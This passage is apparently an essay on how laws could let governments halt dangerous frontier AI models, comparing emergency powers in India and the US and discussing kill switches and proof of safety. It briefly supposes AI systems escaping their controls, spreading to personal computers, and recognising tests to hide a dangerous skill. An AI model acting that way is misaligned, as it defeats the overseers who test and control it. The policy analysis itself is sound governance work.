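Writing limits early does not guarantee that they will be good. India's framers debated their emergency clauses for days in 1949 and still set no time limit on an emergency once parliament had approved it. Better limits came in 1978, after the powers had been abused. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 followed a Senate inquiry that found nearly 470 emergency laws still in force, according to the law professor Oren Gross's *Chaos and Rules* (2003). Legislators seem to write their best limits shortly after something has gone wrong. If so, Congress could hardly have hoped for a less harmful lesson than an 18-day halt that did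 little lasting damage.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in 1922 that no drafting could solve the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* (2010) explains, he held that nobody can foresee what an emergency will be or what it will take to end it, so the law can at most name the person who decides. In his view, the real sovereign is whoever can suspend the law by declaring an exception, and this person also decides what counts as one. After 1933 Schmitt sided with the Nazis and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents.

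Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, cautions that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. An official who can halt any model by calling it a cybersecurity risk has, over one industry, something close to the power Carl Schmitt described: deciding when the normal rules no longer apply.

Schmitt's critics reply that the law can specify who interprets a rule and who has the final word without putting anyone above the law. The encyclopedia adds that many democracies have a legal order even though nobody in them could suspend all of it. Schmitt's argument is weaker still for AI, because a regulator does not need unlimited powers. Legislators cannot foresee which capability will turn out to be dangerous, but they can foresee most of the remedies, such as cutting off users, stopping a training run or securing the model's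 weights. A power to impose such remedies is closer to the Roman dictatorship, which Schmitt himself described as a delegated, time-limited office for defending an existing constitution.

He was partly right, though. In the Campbell case, judges took away the power to define "emergency" from the energy secretary, who then signed another order. Defining the exception in law achieves little if an official can keep declaring it faster than courts can respond.

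Gross also expects rules to fail sometimes, but he wants to preserve the law's authority. Under his "Extra-Legal Measures model", officials may break the law if they believe it necessary to protect the public from calamity, but they must openly admit it. The public then decides, directly or through the legislature, whether to approve. If it refuses, the officials may have to answer for their actions and make reparations. They have a reason to hesitate because they cannot know the public's decision in advance.

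If Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had followed Gross's approach in June, he would have announced that no statute clearly let him halt Anthropic's models, explained why he was halting them anyway, and asked Congress to approve. Instead, he claimed that export law covered the case and published nothing. Gross's approach would at least have kept the ordinary meaning of "export", so a later official could not rely on a stretched one.

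Gross's model has serious weaknesses as a plan for AI. Gross is mainly concerned with violent crises and does not define the circumstances in which officials may act outside the law. A developer could also refuse to obey an order that officials admit is unlawful. Nor can officials be relied on to answer for their actions afterwards, since no trials followed India's 1975 emergency. The model makes more sense as a last resort for events that a halt statute failed to anticipate.

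### A danger that may not pass

Unlike wars, which end, AI capability keeps growing. Lieu's office argues that models get better at escaping their controls as they grow more capable, which would mean that every new generation brings the emergency back. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues in *State of Exception* that suspending the normal legal order was meant to be provisional but became a normal way to govern during the twentieth century. Gross similarly criticizes what he calls the "assumption of separation", the belief that a society can keep emergency measures apart from its ordinary law. He thinks the exception has largely merged with the rule, partly because people get used to the measures and court rulings from the crisis remain as precedents.

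Agamben's thesis is too sweeping, and Canada's nine-day emergency is hard to reconcile with it. But the thesis is still plausible as a warning about AI. A regulator could issue an "emergency" finding every three months, each about a new model, until such findings became the ordinary method of regulation without anyone having voted for the change.

However, the risk from a particular model may fall even as the risk from AI as a whole grows. While a model is offline, other models improve and defenders repair some of the software flaws it could have exploited, so releasing it adds less and less risk. This argument is stronger for hacking than for biology, because engineers can patch a banking system in a week but nobody can protect people against a new pathogen that quickly.

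Permanent control is also not objectionable in itself. Aircraft certification is a permanent requirement for airlines, but people don't regard it as a state of emergency, because it has published standards and ordinary appeals. Agamben and Gross object to the continued use of powers that were meant to be temporary. If a type of model will always be dangerous, legislators should say so and write a permanent rule, which they can debate on its merits.

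### A few companies or the whole population

India's emergency burdened hundreds of millions of people, while a halt order applies to one company with good lawyers. Abuse of a halt order therefore seems less serious, and elaborate safeguards less necessary.

A narrow power over AI companies may face weaker political resistance than a broad one. In an essay for Boston Review, Gross argues that people tolerate extraordinary measures more readily when they believe they can keep the measures separate from ordinary law, and *Chaos and Rules* adds that people expect such measures to fall on others. Gandhi's emergency affected enough families that she lost an election, but few voters would punish a government for ruining an AI company they had never heard of.

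A halt also affects more people than the order names. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) lists software engineering, scientific research and the protection of critical infrastructure among the uses of frontier models. The June order took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to defend computer systems, so it harmed security as well as costing money.

### A government with a stake in the outcome

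A government may be a developer's customer, its political opponent or, if it builds its own models, its competitor. The Pentagon and Anthropic had already fallen out over a contract when Commerce acted in June. Rasser recounts that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, had called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex". TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company was probably unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon and said that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line. A security power is hard to trust when an official who is openly feuding with a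 company describes it as a way to discipline the industry.

Constitutional emergency law has also long had to deal with self-interested officials. Indira Gandhi had a large personal stake in proclaiming her emergency, which she did thirteen days after a court disqualified her from office. The better emergency laws give part of the decision to someone else. Rasser wants Congress to create a separate agency to review the security of AI models, which would put every developer through the same process. He accepts that such an agency could still be captured or politicised, but argues that the existing system is more exposed to both.

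A more awkward difference is that the regulator depends on developers for evidence. A company can play down a danger in its own model or exaggerate one in a competitor's. It may even gain from exaggerating the danger of its own model, because this makes the model seem more powerful. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Generals also have reasons to exaggerate threats, but a government can replace them more easily than a regulator can replace a developer.

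Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that limits on developing and releasing frontier models can be verified, reported and independently audited. Outside testing would give a regulator better evidence than companies' conflicting claims. But the testers need access before an emergency starts, since an auditor who first sees a model on the day of the order will learn little before the first deadline.

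### What must exist for an order to work

Police can enforce a curfew with the staff they already have, but an order to stop an AI model works only if someone knows where the model is running, can stop it there and can check that it has stopped.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that could help with a halt and gives each a preliminary readiness grade. Fifteen face no technical obstacle, twelve need significant work, and eight have no working prototype. The table gives examples.

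| What the authority needs | No technical obstacle | Significant work needed | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know where the chips are | Records of chip shipments; inspections of data centres | Moving AI chips into registered data centres | Chips that securely report their location |
| To stop dangerous work | Controls at the data centre, including switches that disable chips | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Limits built into the chips themselves |
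| To check compliance | Outside tests; protected channels for whistleblowers | Auditors based inside companies | AI systems that audit developers |
| To stop a model from spreading | Restricting who can use it or publish it | Protecting the weights from theft | Models that run only on particular hardware |

Most of these measures concern chips or the people around them, because model weights are much easier to copy and hide. Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

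Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 plan from a Washington think tank for chips that run only with valid authorisation. A halt order ends if officials do nothing, but these chips would stop working if officials did not renew their authorisation. The plan would also give the government, or anyone who stole its credentials, control over every computer that used the chips. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), argues that a mandatory switch would cause disaster. That seems exaggerated for a switch that blocks one account, but less so for one that could disable a country's data centres.

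The order must also go to the right company. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, note that a system's developer may not be the one with the technical means to stop it. If criminals are misusing a commercial model, the developer can close their access. If an agent has escaped, officials may need a cloud company or a network operator to act, and must first find out where the agent is running. They should then choose the least disruptive measure that would work and decide how to check that it has worked.

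A country that invests early in tracking chips and securing models is less likely to need emergency powers of the Indian kind, but even good preparation has limits. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly simple to shut down an AI system confined to data centres, but think tracking down one that has spread to personal computers could be effectively impossible. The options they suggest for further research include cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. These measures would burden everyone in the area, and a government might well want a proclamation of emergency before using them.

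### Published weights and foreign models

An emergency order has little reach over published weights or foreign developers, and the British government cited foreign models when it refused to create a kill switch. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) similarly argues that the June restriction was difficult to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

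Emergency powers have always had such gaps. India's government still found its wartime proclamations useful even though they did not bind the Chinese or Pakistani armies. Similarly, an order that stops only the most capable model can give defenders time to repair software or a regulator time to warn hospitals.

How long an order to halt a model can delay an attacker depends on the model's lead over its rivals. If the model is six months ahead of anything the attacker could get elsewhere, the delay is at most about six months. If the lead is two weeks, a 90-day order would remain a burden for more than two months after most of its benefit had gone. A regulator should therefore have to estimate this lead in each finding. This would also base the length of an order on evidence, unlike the periods in most emergency laws.

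### When a time limit ends a halt too early

A government that ends a state of emergency a month too soon can usually correct the mistake by issuing another proclamation, but releasing a dangerous model a month too soon may be irreversible if somebody uses it for an attack or steals its weights in that month. Barnett and colleagues say that a halt must be designed so that it can be reversed "once safety is assured". An expiry date would end the halt on a fixed day, even if safety had not been assured.

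The problem is that a lack of proof that a model is dangerous differs from proof that it is safe. Suppose a regulator halts a model that has an even chance of hiding a dangerous skill. A test reveals the skill 60 per cent of the time if it exists and never gives a false alarm. If the tests are independent of one another, then

*chance that the model is dangerous after n clean tests = 0.4ⁿ ÷ (1 + 0.4ⁿ)*

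Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of having a dangerous skill. A safe model always passes the test for that skill, and a dangerous one passes 40 per cent of the time. After one clean test the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 29 per cent, and after two it falls to 14 per cent. The regulator would then have no positive evidence of danger, so it could not honestly make the fresh finding of danger needed to renew the emergency order. The order would lapse, and a model with a one-in-seven chance of being dangerous would go back on the market. Bringing the chance below 1 per cent would take six clean tests. If the model can recognise a test and hide the skill, the results are no longer independent, and even six clean tests might be weak evidence that it is safe.

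Making the developer prove that the model is safe would avoid this mistake, but the halt might then never end, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless in every use.

A better rule would divide the burden of proof. The regulator would have to present evidence of a specific danger, and the developer would then have to show that it had dealt with that danger. The regulator could not keep renewing the order by raising a different worry each time. If the question were still open at the deadline, the model could return to vetted users first, as Mythos 5 did in June. This would limit the harm from lifting the order too early or keeping it too long, although vetting would help little against a model that might act dangerously on its own.

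### One model or the whole field

In *Trump’s Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argues that the June halt shows a worldwide stop is possible. The halt is weak evidence for that. Lutnick sent a letter to one company about two models on servers it controlled, and the company complied the same evening. A moratorium would have to bind developers in rival countries, some of whom are unknown, and cover training that outsiders cannot see.

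Barnett and colleagues describe two ways to attempt it. One would stop the production of new AI chips, which is concentrated in dozens of advanced factories. Rival governments could check fairly easily that production had stopped, since satellite images and electricity use would help show whether a factory was running. Barnett and colleagues think that acting early enough could delay dangerous AI by decades. The other plan, "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that governments do little until AI has already caused substantial harm. They would then shut down the immediate threat, monitor computing power worldwide and ban some research.

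Emergency law offers a model for the first days of a worldwide AI pause, but for very little after that. An order against one model can include a condition for lifting it, because the model has a fault that its developer wants to repair. A worldwide pause has no such fault or developer on which to base a condition. A restriction meant to last for decades is not temporary, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand international authority over AI development. Such a change needs a treaty and ordinary legislation that voters can reverse.

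A halt law should also prevent officials from stopping the whole field without asking the legislature. A Secretary could do that by halting every model above a certain size, or by issuing identical findings against one developer after another. Requiring separate evidence about each named model would make either approach much harder.
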